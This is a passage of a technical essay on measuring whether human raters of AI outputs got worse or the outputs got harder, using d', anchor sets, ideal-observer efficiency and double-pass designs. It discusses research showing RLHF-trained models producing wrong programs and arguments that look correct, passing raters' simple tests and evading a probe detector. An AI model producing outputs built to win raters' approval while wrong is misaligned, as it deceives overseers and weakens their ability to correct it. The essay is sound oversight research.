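Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to group answers by the score they first received. Within each group, they compare the marks later scorers give to the old answers with the marks a second scorer gave at the time of the original exam to answers with the same first score. If scoring hasn't changed, the two sets of marks should be similar. A weighted combination of these comparisons gives an overall test.

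They tried this on simulated exams. When scoring hadn't changed, the usual paired test gave far too many false alarms if the sample contained equal numbers of answers with each score. It worked properly only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original exam. The new method gave false alarms about 2% of the time with either kind of sample, and its best version detected real changes in 79% of cases on average. Organisations often have good reasons to select answers by score. For example, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of US school students, includes extra answers with rare scores so that it can diagnose and correct scoring problems.

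The same problem can affect AI judges. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) point out in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that it arises whenever one group of raters, or a scoring engine, marks a set of answers and another group then marks a selection of them.

### How an anchor set can mislead

Choosing anchors by their gold labels doesn't distort d′, provided the labels don't come from the raters under study, but choosing them by the raters' own verdicts does. Gold labels are safe to use because H and F are calculated separately for correct and wrong outputs, so neither rate depends on the proportion of each in the set.

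In the earlier example, the output spread is 0.8, rater noise is 0.6 and d′ is 1.5. If a researcher wants clear cases and keeps only the outputs that an early rater judged correctly, that rater's verdicts on these anchors are perfect by construction. New raters who are exactly as good would approve 87% of the correct anchors and 13% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. They would look much worse than the early rater on the same anchors, but much better when compared with the early d′ of 1.5 on all outputs, even though they are equally good.

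Licht and colleagues used similar anchors. Every evaluator in their study scored the same 1,000 sentence pairs, and the researchers used those scores to adjust for leniency. If the agreed average for the set was 3.0 and an evaluator's average was 3.2, they subtracted 0.2 from that evaluator's other scores. They had chosen the pairs partly because earlier evaluators agreed on them. That is reasonable for putting evaluators on a common scale, but such a set would contain few of the borderline cases where a loss of discrimination is likely to show. Subtracting a constant also can't correct for such a loss, because it moves the scores of good and bad translations by the same amount.

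Anchors that are too easy can hide a decline even if the researcher chose them at random. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the early raters approved 10% of outputs with obvious errors and 50% of those with subtle ones. The later raters still approve 10% of outputs with obvious errors but 80% of those with subtle ones. H is 0.80 throughout. Nine-tenths of the wrong anchors contain obvious errors, while three-quarters of the new policy's wrong outputs contain subtle ones.

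| | F on anchors | d′ on anchors | F on new outputs | d′ on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early raters | 0.14 | 1.92 | 0.40 | 1.09 (never measured) |
| Later raters | 0.17 | 1.80 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Judging by the anchor set, the raters account for only about 0.13 of the fall in d′, but the same decline in the raters lowers d′ by 0.57 on the new outputs. To fix this, researchers should include plenty of old outputs with subtle errors and report F for each type of error as well as the overall d′. They should classify the errors by examining the outputs, not by which ones the early raters missed.

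Returning raters may remember the anchors. If they repeat their old verdicts from memory, the test won't show a decline in how carefully they check, and they'll seem to have improved if they have since learned the right answers. Haygood and colleagues report that people who viewed sets of 20 to 40 medical images recognised them slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to days. A gap of 50 days removed any conscious memory. An argument about a striking topic may be easier to remember than a scan, though. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* warns that people may remember difficult cases for a long time, and that their standards can change during a long gap. Such changes are a problem for a researcher who wants to hold the raters constant, but anchors are meant to detect them, so here a long gap is mostly an advantage. It is safer to divide the anchors into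 groups and give each returning rater a group they haven't seen.

The new outputs can also affect how raters judge the anchors. After ten fluent arguments, a clumsy but correct old one may look worse than it would alone, or a rater who has just caught a well-disguised error may become suspicious of everything. If the order is random, this affects both sets of outputs, so the comparison between 1.4 and 0.9 stays roughly fair. But the drop from 1.5 to 1.4 might come from reading the new outputs during the study rather than from any change since the first measurement.

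To test for this, the researcher can give a random half of the later raters a block of anchors before they see any new outputs. If these raters score 1.5 on the anchors and the others score 1.4, exposure to the new outputs probably explains the difference. Wolfe's results suggest that withholding feedback will help, since blocks without feedback did not significantly affect the next block. They also suggest that a break between blocks may not be enough, because a delay did not significantly change the carry-over. However, his participants judged images of skin, and the task involved no attempt to persuade them.

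### Why a study needs many outputs

A researcher with a fixed budget can collect many verdicts on a few outputs or a few verdicts on many outputs. The first is often easier because it requires fewer gold labels, which are expensive, but it makes the results look far more precise than they are.

Lie-detection researchers face the same choice, except that their raters judge senders instead of outputs. In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, Levine et al. (2021) used data from a real experiment in which 50 people judged one another's true and false answers, giving 19,348 usable judgments. They drew thousands of smaller simulated experiments from these data and measured how much average accuracy varied between them.

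With one sender and 100 judges, accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points from one simulated experiment to the next. Increasing the number of judges to 1,000 reduced this only to 6.0 points. With 20 senders and 50 judges each, which also makes 1,000 judgments, the standard deviation was 2.1 points. Adding judges can average out their inconsistency, but if the only sender happens to be a transparent liar, they will all find the task easy. Levine et al. recommend at least 20 senders with 50 judges to keep average accuracy within ten points of its usual value, which is a very loose target for a study that needs to explain a difference in d′.

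A simple formula gives the size of the problem for model outputs. Suppose that there are n correct and n wrong outputs, that each receives R verdicts, and that the total standard deviation, S, is 1. If researchers could observe perceived correctness directly, the standard error of d′ would be about

√[(2/n) × (output spread² + rater noise²/R)].

More verdicts per output reduce only the part that comes from rater noise. More outputs reduce both parts. With an output spread of 0.8 and rater noise of 0.6, the same 2,000 verdicts give very different precision:

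| Outputs of each kind | Verdicts per output | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.04 |

A researcher who has 50 verdicts on each of 40 outputs and treats them as 2,000 independent observations will calculate a standard error of about 0.04, when the true figure is 0.25. Approvals and rejections contain less information than the impressions behind them, so real standard errors will be somewhat larger in every row. The analysis should allow for chance in the choice of both outputs and raters, for example by using a mixed model with random effects for both.

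Estimating the outputs' part of a fall in d′ takes more outputs than estimating the raters' part with the same precision. The raters' part compares early and later raters on the same anchors, so an unusually easy or hard selection affects both scores in much the same way and largely cancels out. The outputs' part compares the later raters' scores on the anchors and the new outputs, which are different samples, so the effects of selection don't cancel. With 20 outputs of each kind in each set and ten verdicts on each output, the raters' part of 0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.08, and the outputs' part of 0.5 would have one of about 0.37. The larger part could then easily be due to which outputs the researcher happened to pick. With 200 of each kind, the standard errors would be about 0.03 and 0.12.

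These figures leave out differences in skill between raters, which may be large when people check programs or arguments. If d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference in average d′ between two separately recruited panels of ten would have a standard error of 0.13, even on identical outputs. A raters' part of 0.1 could then be due entirely to who was recruited. Bringing back some of the early raters reduces this problem, because the researcher can compare each person's later verdicts with their earlier ones.

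## Finding out whether raters missed evidence that was there

Suppose raters judge an anchor set of old outputs as well as they ever did, so the fall in d′ is specific to the new outputs. The new outputs could be harder in two ways. They may provide less evidence of their errors, even counting everything else the rater can consult. For example, raters with no source to check can't tell an answer that gives the wrong year for a battle from one that gives the right year. Or the evidence may still be there, but the raters' way of looking no longer finds it, as when a program fails only on inputs nobody tries. H and F can be the same in both cases, so researchers need other comparisons to tell them apart.

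### Comparing raters with a better-placed judge

Researchers who study vision and hearing have long had this problem. When someone detects a faint pattern less often under new conditions, the image may carry less information, or the person may be using less of it. In 1958, Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall published a way to separate these explanations, which Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009) describe in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*. It compares the person with an ideal observer, a theoretical machine that makes the best possible use of the available information. The result is the efficiency,

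η = (d′ of the raters / d′ of the reference judge)²,

where the reference judge was originally the ideal observer. An efficiency of 1 then means that the person wastes nothing.

The squaring makes efficiency work like a share of the evidence. If an output contains n independent and equally useful clues, a judge who combines them all well has √n times the d′ of a judge who uses only one. So a rater with half the reference judge's d′ does as well as the reference judge would with a quarter of the clues.

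According to Tanner's *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, an ideal observer calculates how probable the exact input would be if the signal were present and if there were only noise, and it says "yes" when the ratio of the first probability to the second is high enough. Building one requires knowing every signal that might occur, the properties of the noise, how the signal and noise combine, and what the machine should maximise. Experimenters who create their own tones and noise know all this. But Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, warns that measuring the information in most real-world tasks may be impossible, because it depends on everything that could occur and how often each possibility occurs.

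Nobody can build an ideal observer for arguments, because that would require listing every argument a policy might write, with its probability. For programs, an ideal observer would be useless even if someone could build one. A program's text and the problem statement together determine whether the program is correct, so a judge with unlimited computing power would never make a mistake. Its d′ would be infinite both before and after training, and every human's efficiency would be zero. It therefore only makes sense to ask how much evidence a program contains for a judge with stated limits, such as an expert programmer with an hour and a computer.

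A practical reference judge could be an expert, or an ordinary rater with more time or better tools. Suppose the raters' d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and experts judge the same outputs:

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' d′ | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Experts' d′, if the experts also do worse | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Raters' efficiency in that case | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Experts' d′, if the experts do as well as before | 3.0 | 3.0 |
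| Raters' efficiency in that case | 0.25 | 0.09 |

If the experts' d′ stays at 3.0, the new outputs must still contain plenty of evidence, because the experts found it. A fall to 1.8 is less conclusive. The evidence may have gone, but the experts may also rely on the same checks as the raters and have the same trouble with them. A steady efficiency of 0.25 shows that the raters' d′ fell by no greater a proportion than the experts', but it doesn't rule out that someone could have done better than both.

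Using this kind of comparison, Geisler found that differences in the stimuli, and in the eye's optics and light receptors, could explain many effects that researchers had attributed to processing in the nervous system. Geisler also notes that the comparison tends to be most informative when real and ideal performance are close. A rater with an efficiency of 0.25 is far below the reference judge, so several explanations could account for the gap.

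Giving raters one advantage at a time can narrow down these possibilities. Tanner's group did something similar with people listening for a faint tone in noise. Unlike an ideal observer, which knows the tone exactly, people have to remember it. The experimenters added a continuous tone of the same frequency and phase to the noise, so listeners no longer had to remember those two properties. When the added tone also started and stopped with the signal, listeners performed as if their only remaining handicap was some extra noise.

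Raters of programs might be given two advantages, extra time and a tool that generates difficult test inputs. Suppose that having an hour instead of ten minutes raises d′ from 1.5 to 2.0 on the old programs and from 0.9 to 1.2 on the new ones, and that with the tool d′ is 2.1 on both. Extra time raises d′ by a third on both sets, so the new programs remain harder. The tool removes the difference, which shows that the new programs still contained the evidence and that the raters' own tests missed it.

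Researchers can also compare the raters with a judge who has less information. Gold and colleagues point out that if a person outperforms an ideal observer that lacks some of the information, the person must be using what the observer lacks. In a question-answering study, researchers could have some people judge the arguments without the passage. This test is less strict than a comparison with an ideal observer, which would make better use of the arguments than these people do, but raters with the passage should still do better if reading it helps them. If their advantage disappears after preference training, their way of using the passage has stopped working.

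The reference judge should use a different method from the one that produced the gold labels. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, another untimed reader would score well partly by making the same mistakes as the untimed readers who set the labels. For programs, a judge who ran the full official set of tests would reproduce the gold labels.

Efficiency also takes a lot of data to estimate, because an expert with a d′ of 3.0 and no preference for either verdict makes only about seven mistakes per 100 outputs. If each round had 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, each judged once by a rater and once by an expert, the efficiencies of 0.25 and 0.09 would have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.04. The difference between them would be less than twice its standard error.

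### Showing the same output twice

Raters may fall short of an ideal observer because they are inconsistent or because they consistently overlook some of the evidence. *Contrast discrimination in noise* (Legge, Kersten and Burgess, 1987) describes the same distinction in vision, between internal noise and poor sampling of the information. Efficiency combines both into one number, but having the same person judge an output twice helps to separate them.

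If the rater doesn't remember the output, whatever the output contributes to perceived correctness is the same both times, and the rater noise is new. The correlation between the two impressions, among outputs of one kind, is therefore

ρ = output spread² / (output spread² + rater noise²).

Researchers call this design a double pass. Green used repeated judgments to study hearing in 1964, and Burgess and Colborne used them to study vision in 1988. White and Burge used the formula above in their depth experiment.

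Cases A and B have the same H and F but different correlations. With an output spread of 0.8, the correlation ρ is 0.64 in case A, where only the wrong outputs changed and rater noise stayed at 0.6, and 0.23 in case B, where rater noise rose to 1.46.

Researchers see only verdicts, not impressions, so they have to estimate ρ from how often the verdicts match. White and Burge counted each possible pair of answers and found the value of ρ that made the counts most probable. In the example, the same rater would be expected to repeat a verdict this often:

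| | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 79% | 79% | 69% |
| Wrong outputs | 79% | 72% | 58% |
| ρ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The percentages alone can mislead. In case A, raters repeat their verdicts on wrong outputs less often than at the start, even though they are no noisier, because more of those outputs now lie near the criterion, where a small change in the rater's impression reverses the verdict. Estimating ρ corrects for this.

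Mixing correct and wrong outputs causes a similar error, because the gap between their means adds to the correlation. If half the outputs are correct, the mixed correlation falls from 0.77 at the start to 0.70 in case A, again with no change in the raters. Confidence ratings from the raters can improve the estimate, and *Forgetting in visual working memory* uses a version of the double pass that works with rating scales.

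Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri applied the method to reading in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (2012). They used data from 39 people who had decided whether each of more than 28,000 strings of letters was a Dutch word. Block 50 repeated the first block of 500 strings, usually several weeks and more than 20,000 decisions later, so people were unlikely to remember their answers. The original equations assume that people favour neither answer, but these people leaned towards "not a word", so the researchers used a version that allows for bias.

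People gave the same answer on about 83% of the repeated strings. Their noise was about 0.6 times the spread of the strings, which makes ρ about 0.74. Diependaele and colleagues cite an average ratio of 1.35 for a wide range of perceptual tasks, which makes ρ about 0.35. These values are so far apart that a researcher has to measure rater noise for the task in question instead of using a typical figure. The reading experiment removed people whose accuracy stayed below 85%, and the more accurate participants were less noisy, so an ordinary panel might have been less consistent.

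Consistency also depended on the words. People repeated 90% of their answers for strings that weren't words and 76% for real words, and their answers for the rarest words were close to guesses. Similarly, if training removes the signs that raters rely on in model outputs, they may have to guess, and their verdicts will become less consistent even though they are as able and attentive as before.

A lower ρ on the new outputs can therefore mean that the raters have become noisier in general or that the outputs have become more alike. If the output spread drops from 0.8 to 0.33, ρ drops to 0.23 even if rater noise stays at 0.6. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers can have raters judge some anchors twice at both measurements. If raters still judge the anchors in the same way, a lower ρ on the anchors means more rater noise.

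Repeat judgments can't be used to detect consistent carelessness, because a rater who never checks quotations will overlook the same misquotation both times. If all the raters stopped checking between two measurements, d′ could fall while ρ stayed at 0.64. A steady ρ on the anchors makes extra noise an unlikely explanation for the fall, but it doesn't show whether the outputs changed or the raters adopted a worse method.

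### Checking whether raters approve the same wrong outputs

Rater noise should scatter errors, so that one person approves a wrong output and the next rejects it. But if an output is misleading, or all the raters use a method that can't catch its error, many will approve it. Suppose the raters differ only through noise. If one rater approves a wrong output, a second will approve it about 69% of the time in case A and about 52% in case B. If approvals of wrong outputs were unrelated, the rate would equal F, which is 44%.

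Wen and colleagues' programming figures suggest that raters made some of the same errors. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the gold labels and at 0.63 with one another. If the raters had shared only some ability to recognise correct programs, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about 0.49², or 0.24. They must have responded similarly to other features of the programs, such as whether a program passed simple tests. But 0.63 is a single overall figure, so we can't tell from it whether raters shared more errors after preference training than before.

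Raters may make different errors because of noise, or because each has a consistent method that differs from the others'. In Nixon and Bell's *Reliability of Ratings in an Auditory Signal‐Detection Experiment* (1971), four listeners rated 100 sounds on ten occasions, deciding whether each contained a tone. Listeners could be quite consistent about a sound and still disagree with one another.

White and Burge correct for noise by dividing the correlation between two people by the square root of the product of their correlations with themselves. If two raters correlate at 0.32 with each other and each at 0.64 with themselves, the corrected figure is 0.32/0.64, or 0.5. Half of the variance in their stable impressions is shared, and the other half is particular to each rater. If they also correlated at 0.64 with each other, the corrected figure would be 1, and noise would be the only difference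 between them.

Raters may make the same errors because of the outputs or because of something they have in common. Those who follow the same instructions may all skip the same check, and those who consult the same chatbot may repeat its mistakes. An experimenter can investigate this by randomly assigning some raters a different method, such as testing programs on large inputs as well as small ones. If these raters reject faulty programs that the others approve, the others missed evidence they could have found.

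### When a method of checking stops working

The trained policy's wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment are a hard case, because they could pass all of a rater's simple tests and still fail the official set. In the pilot study, raters' tests avoided large numbers and complicated strings. Raters also often began by looking for code likely to fail in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list. One of the untrained policy's programs had an obvious fault of this kind, but the trained policy made such faults less often.

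One view is that training exploited a gap in the raters' method that a better method would have closed. The evidence was available, since running a program on the right input would expose the fault. In the example where the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, four of those tests chosen at random would have exposed the fault more than 99% of the time. The method was also weak before training, when raters approved 29.6% of wrong programs.

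The other view is that the programs were hard for raters of this kind to judge. The official tests come with the right answers, but raters have to work out for themselves what a program should produce. They can do that by hand for a list of three numbers, but for a list of ten thousand they often need to write a correct program of their own. Simple tests are therefore a sensible choice for someone with ten minutes. Reading the code might have helped, but the trained policy's code was harder to read.

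How much extra testing would help depends on the fault. If a fault shows up in 5% of the tests a rater might write, four independent tests will catch it 19% of the time and 34 will catch it 83% of the time. If it shows up only with inputs larger than any the rater tries, more tests of the same kind won't catch it, and the rater would have to try larger inputs.

These views are compatible. The programs contained evidence that a better-equipped judge could have used, and raters with ten minutes and their usual methods had trouble finding it. The views differ on which judge to use for comparison. The raters' efficiency might fall sharply when measured against raters with a good test generator, yet might not change at all when measured against other students with ten minutes. Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with different abilities as a limitation, so we don't know how much of the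 gap more skilled programmers would have closed.

Similarly, in the reading task, some arguments for wrong answers quoted carefully selected fragments of the passage, so a rater who checked the quotations would find them genuine. The evidence of the error is in the surrounding text, which a rater with three minutes may not read.

Raters' efficiency can fall sharply even if the raters haven't got worse. Suppose that raters' simple tests give them a d′ of 1.5 on the old programs. Experts run the same tests and also use a test generator that alone would give them a d′ of 2.6. If the two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add, so the experts' d′ is √(1.5² + 2.6²), or 3.0. Training then makes the simple tests less informative, lowering their d′ to 0.9, while the generator works as well as before. The experts' d′ falls only slightly, to √(0.9² + 2.6²), or about 2.75. The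 raters' efficiency falls from 0.25 to 0.11, although they run the same kind of tests with the same care.

Efficiency can change because the same perceptual process suits one set of stimuli better than another. Gold and colleagues attribute any change in efficiency to processes within the observer, but they also say that low efficiency can mean that a task doesn't suit the observer's perceptual system. In Conrey and Gold (2009), people were more efficient at some visual tasks when the noise was coarse than when it contained detail at every scale, and they seemed to use different strategies for the two kinds of noise. Lower internal noise accounted for part of the advantage of coarse noise with striped patches, but not with objects. These results don't suggest that the observers' eyesight got worse between conditions.

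## Wording the result and choosing a remedy

Many readers will remember how a researcher words a fall in d′ but not the study design behind it. Two d′ values, one from before preference training and one from after, are not enough to support either "raters got worse" or "the outputs got harder." How much a researcher can claim beyond the fall itself depends on which raters judged which outputs.

### What each design allows a researcher to claim

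| Design | Strongest claim the data support | Claim the data don't support |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters judged the old and the new outputs | "The second panel told correct from wrong outputs less well than the first panel had." | "Raters got worse", or "the outputs got harder" |
| The same raters judged both sets, in random order and without knowing the source | "The new outputs were harder for these raters to judge." | "The raters' ability declined" |
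| Later raters did as well as early ones on an anchor set | "We found no sizeable decline on old outputs, so the new outputs probably explain most of the fall." | "The raters didn't change" |
| Later raters did worse on an anchor set | "Later raters judged the same outputs less well, so the raters or their working conditions changed." | "The outputs didn't get harder" |
| Mixed design, plus experts who did as well on the new outputs as on the old | "The new outputs still contained evidence of their errors, and our raters missed it." | "Our raters became careless" |
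| Mixed design, plus experts who also did worse on the new outputs | "The new outputs were harder for both groups." | "The evidence of the errors has gone" |

An anchor set shows that the raters were stable only if it rules out a sizeable decline. Suppose d′ on the anchors fell by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.15. The fall isn't significant, but the true decline could still be 0.3, which would be half of a total fall of 0.6. The accurate wording would then be "We could not tell whether the raters had changed."

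None of the claims in the table mentions preference training. To say that training made the outputs harder, a researcher needs two policies that differ only in that training, such as the same model before and after it. Successive commercial models don't qualify, because their developers will have changed many other things.

### How published papers word it

Wen and colleagues' heading "RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to humans", one of the two quoted earlier, fits their design because one blinded panel judged both policies' outputs. It is still a little broad, since the judges had three or ten minutes per output and critics consider the RLHF training setup untypical.

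The other heading, "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate", doesn't fit the evidence under it. Training changed the policy, and nobody measured the raters before and after it. The same people made more errors on the trained policy's outputs than on the untrained policy's. "RLHF makes outputs harder for humans to evaluate" would describe that result, and the paper's abstract comes close with "makes the model harder to evaluate". The introduction also suggests that the people changed when it says the subjects "become worse at evaluating LM's outputs". "Were worse at evaluating the trained policy's outputs" would keep the finding without that suggestion.

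Several papers from 2026 also report d′ for people judging AI outputs. In most of them, people judge who wrote a text, not whether it is correct, but the same choice of wording arises. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), people saw two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Some had to pick the AI's answer and others the human's. With GPT-4, d′ was 1.36 for picking the AI's answer and 1.10 for picking the human's. With GPT-5, the figures were 0.77 and 0.27.

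Different people judged the two sets, about 1,900 per set, and each made only one judgment. By itself, this design belongs in the first row of the table. But Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, which is evidence, independent of the raters, that the texts had become more alike. GPT-5 reached a d′ of about 2 when judging the same GPT-5 texts, so they still contained plenty of evidence. The paper's main wording, that the information became "more difficult for human interrogators to extract", fits these results well.

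Zhao and colleagues write that the task became "intrinsically more difficult for humans". That goes too far, because in the version where people had to pick the AI's answer, frequent chatbot users did better than others on the GPT-5 texts. The others still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's texts from people's but did not distinguish GPT-5's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had failed to update their strategies. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that their method stopped working, not that they lost skill.

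A word can also imply a fall that nobody measured. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work in online groups, many of which included AI agents posing as ordinary teammates. Afterwards, people judged whether each teammate was human. Their d′ was 0.12, and the paper reports that discrimination "collapses to chance levels", although there was no earlier measurement to compare it with. "Participants hardly distinguished AI teammates from human ones" would describe the result without implying a fall.

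Yan and colleagues are more careful about the cause. They separate the information available in the conversations from people's use of it, and show that a classifier could rank a random AI teammate above a random human one about 98% of the time. But the classifier learned from labelled conversations, while the participants didn't know as they chatted that some teammates might be AI. The comparison therefore shows that the evidence existed, but not that a person in their position could have used it.

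Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, provide a good model for reporting a low d′. They asked 103 people to judge answers that the researchers had written and labelled as coming from ChatGPT or a computer. Some answers were to trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is €0.10, but the correct answer is €0.05. On these questions d′ was slightly below zero with either label. The researchers conclude that people's verdicts "did not reliably distinguish the correct and incorrect answer sets". This wording limits the result to particular answers, and Fabio and colleagues add that they can't tell whether people failed to check, misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention.

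The caution is justified. On simple sums, the same people accepted 99% of correct answers labelled as ChatGPT's and 92% of those labelled as a computer's, so they weren't rejecting answers at random. No trick question appeared with both its right and its wrong answer, so differences between the questions may also have affected d′.

Authors often call d′ "ability", which causes the most trouble when they compare groups. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines d′ as the advice-taker's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect. It reports "stark differences in discrimination ability" across ten datasets, which include dermatologists looking at skin lesions and online workers reading hotel reviews. But the people, the cases and the AI systems all differed. "d′ differed greatly between datasets" would report the finding without attributing it to the people.

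### Is "raters got worse" harmless shorthand?

Someone might object that this is pedantic, because raters who approve more wrong outputs than before are performing worse, and "raters got worse at evaluating" is a short way to say so.

Ordinary English supports this wording up to a point. We say that fog weakens drivers' ability to see the road without meaning that their eyesight has worsened. Similarly, "ability to evaluate" can mean how well people evaluate the outputs in front of them. Wen and colleagues describe their design clearly, so a careful reader of the whole paper won't be misled.

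But everyone can see the fog, while a reader of a summary or a headline can't see how the outputs changed. That reader will most naturally take "raters got worse" to describe the people, and may make false predictions as a result.

If the raters have got worse, they should now also do worse on old outputs. The distinction matters to a company whose panel judges outputs from two products, only one of which has a newly trained policy. If the raters have got worse, the company should distrust their recent verdicts on both products. If only the new policy's wrong outputs have become more convincing, the verdicts on the other product are as reliable as before, and discarding them would waste money.

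Another false prediction is that new raters would do better. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images into two categories with advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%. People's d′ for sorting the images started at about 2.0, fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor, and went back to 2.0.

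This d′ measures how well people sorted the images with help, not how well they judged the advice. But the same people took part throughout, and their results recovered when the advice did. If a manager had replaced them all at the low point, the new staff's d′ would probably have been about 2.0 in the last phase, and the manager would have credited them with the recovery.

### Does the cause matter if oversight failed?

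A more practical objection is that the cause doesn't matter, because if F has risen from 23% to 44%, raters now accept almost half of the wrong outputs.

For some decisions, the cause of the fall in d′ doesn't matter. A developer deciding today whether to rely on the panel's approval, for example, needs to know F and how many outputs are wrong. Even then, a lower d′ alone doesn't show that oversight has failed, because training that corrects the obvious errors can lower d′ while raters approve fewer wrong outputs.

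The cause matters when the developer tries to fix the problem. Take the earlier cases A (more convincing wrong outputs) and B (noisier, more lenient raters), in which d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.9. Suppose the developer now has four raters judge every output and averages their confidence ratings. If the ratings reflect the raters' impressions and their noise is independent, averaging halves the rater noise:

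| | Case A: outputs changed | Case B: raters changed |
|---|---|---|
| d′ with one rater per output | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| d′ with four raters averaged | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| d′ with no rater noise at all | 1.13 | 1.88 |

Spending four times as much on rating nearly restores the original d′ in case B but raises it only a little in case A. Even perfectly consistent raters wouldn't get back to a d′ of 1.5 there, because the wrong outputs would still look too much like correct ones.

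*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its oversight framework. It lists badly designed interfaces, poorly presented relevant cues and too little time as obstacles to noticing a problem, and separately lists shortcomings in people's attention, motivation and training.

#### When the raters have changed

If raters do worse on the anchor set, rest, shorter shifts, retraining and replacement all make sense, but the choice depends on what changed. Tired raters need rest, while a panel that lost its best members needs better recruitment. If d′ on the anchors is steady and raters have only become more lenient in their criterion, reminding them of the standard may be enough.

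Training can improve discrimination, but it doesn't always. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised on 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. Their d′ for telling the two apart rose by 0.36, with no significant change in criterion. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that listeners' brain responses changed after training but their discrimination did not improve.

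#### When the outputs have become harder

If raters do as well as ever on old outputs, rest is unlikely to help much, but more time, better tools and expert checks may. For example, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing people web search results helped them detect a language model's false statements. The search results also lowered people's opinion of the model, so a developer who wants good reviews has a reason not to offer this tool.

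Training can help here too, but it has to teach a new method, because a refresher course in the old one wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest telling people to look at punctuation and typing errors instead of length. A general warning may not help. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and these participants gained slightly less from its advice than the others did.

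An automatic detector may not be a reliable replacement for the raters' judgment. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It was hardly better than chance at recognising flawed programs from the policy trained with RLHF, though it was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs. Wen and colleagues also mention tools that help people directly, such as generated test cases and written critiques, but note that few researchers have tried these on subtle, misleading errors.

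Another option is to change how people and AI work together, though this can solve a different problem from the one a developer has. Berger and colleagues had a person and an AI decide independently, with a second person deciding when they disagreed. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. When people initially disagreed with the AI's advice, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong.

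Those averages give almost the same d′ for people with advice (about 0.43) and the tiebreakers (about 0.48), but the criterion, c, differs much more (about +0.63 and −0.31). Most of the gain therefore came from siding with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is right 77% of the time, as it was in these datasets. This arrangement could make things worse for a developer worried about wrong outputs getting through.

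The developer can also address the source of the problem by changing the training reward. Rewarding correctness itself reduced the problem in Wen and colleagues' control runs, but it requires reliable gold labels during training, which are expensive or unavailable for many tasks. The developer could instead reward solutions that a weaker model can check, but this lowered accuracy somewhat in the experiment with mathematics problems.

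If training keeps rewarding the raters' approval, remedies aimed at the raters may become less effective over time. Once raters have a tool that catches one kind of error, training no longer rewards that error, but it can still reward errors the tool misses. The developer should therefore measure F again after each round of training, with and without the tool.

### Why a higher d′ doesn't mean better raters

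The same reasoning applies to comparisons between studies. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people distinguishing real faces from synthetic ones had an average d′ of 0.90, while Yan and colleagues' participants scored 0.12 when judging their teammates. The first group weren't necessarily better judges, because any cues that reveal a synthetic face differ from those that reveal an AI teammate. Yan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both recruited through Prolific, yet their d′ values ranged from 0.12 to 1.36.

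The task also affects d′. Zhao and colleagues' participants chose between two answers shown one after the other, so they had two pieces of evidence for each decision. Under the usual assumptions, this makes z(H) − z(F) √2 times what it would be if people judged single answers. The 1.36 for GPT-4 texts corresponds to about 0.96 on the single-answer scale.

The number of outputs can matter as much. Fabio and colleagues gave each person five correct and five wrong trick answers under each label, and used the usual correction for rates of 0 or 1. With that correction, judging all ten answers correctly gives a d′ of about 2.8, whereas a perfect score on 100 answers of each kind gives about 5.2. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends estimating d′ across several test items because a single item contains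 few errors.

Even within one study, d′ may rise because the outputs have become easier to judge. For example, if a policy starts producing gibberish that the study counts as wrong, d′ will rise with the same raters, but oversight won't have improved.

The intelligence analysts' improvement is more convincing because some analysts saw one set of images before training and another set afterwards, while others saw the sets in the opposite order. Averaging over the two orders cancels any difference in difficulty between the sets, so the rise of 0.36 must reflect a change in the analysts.

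### What a study should report

Readers can check the wording of a result only if they know how the researchers got it. A report should include:

- Who the raters were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, whom they excluded, and how many people took part in both rounds.
- Which policies produced the outputs, how the researchers sampled the questions and outputs, how many outputs were correct and wrong, and whether refusals counted as wrong.
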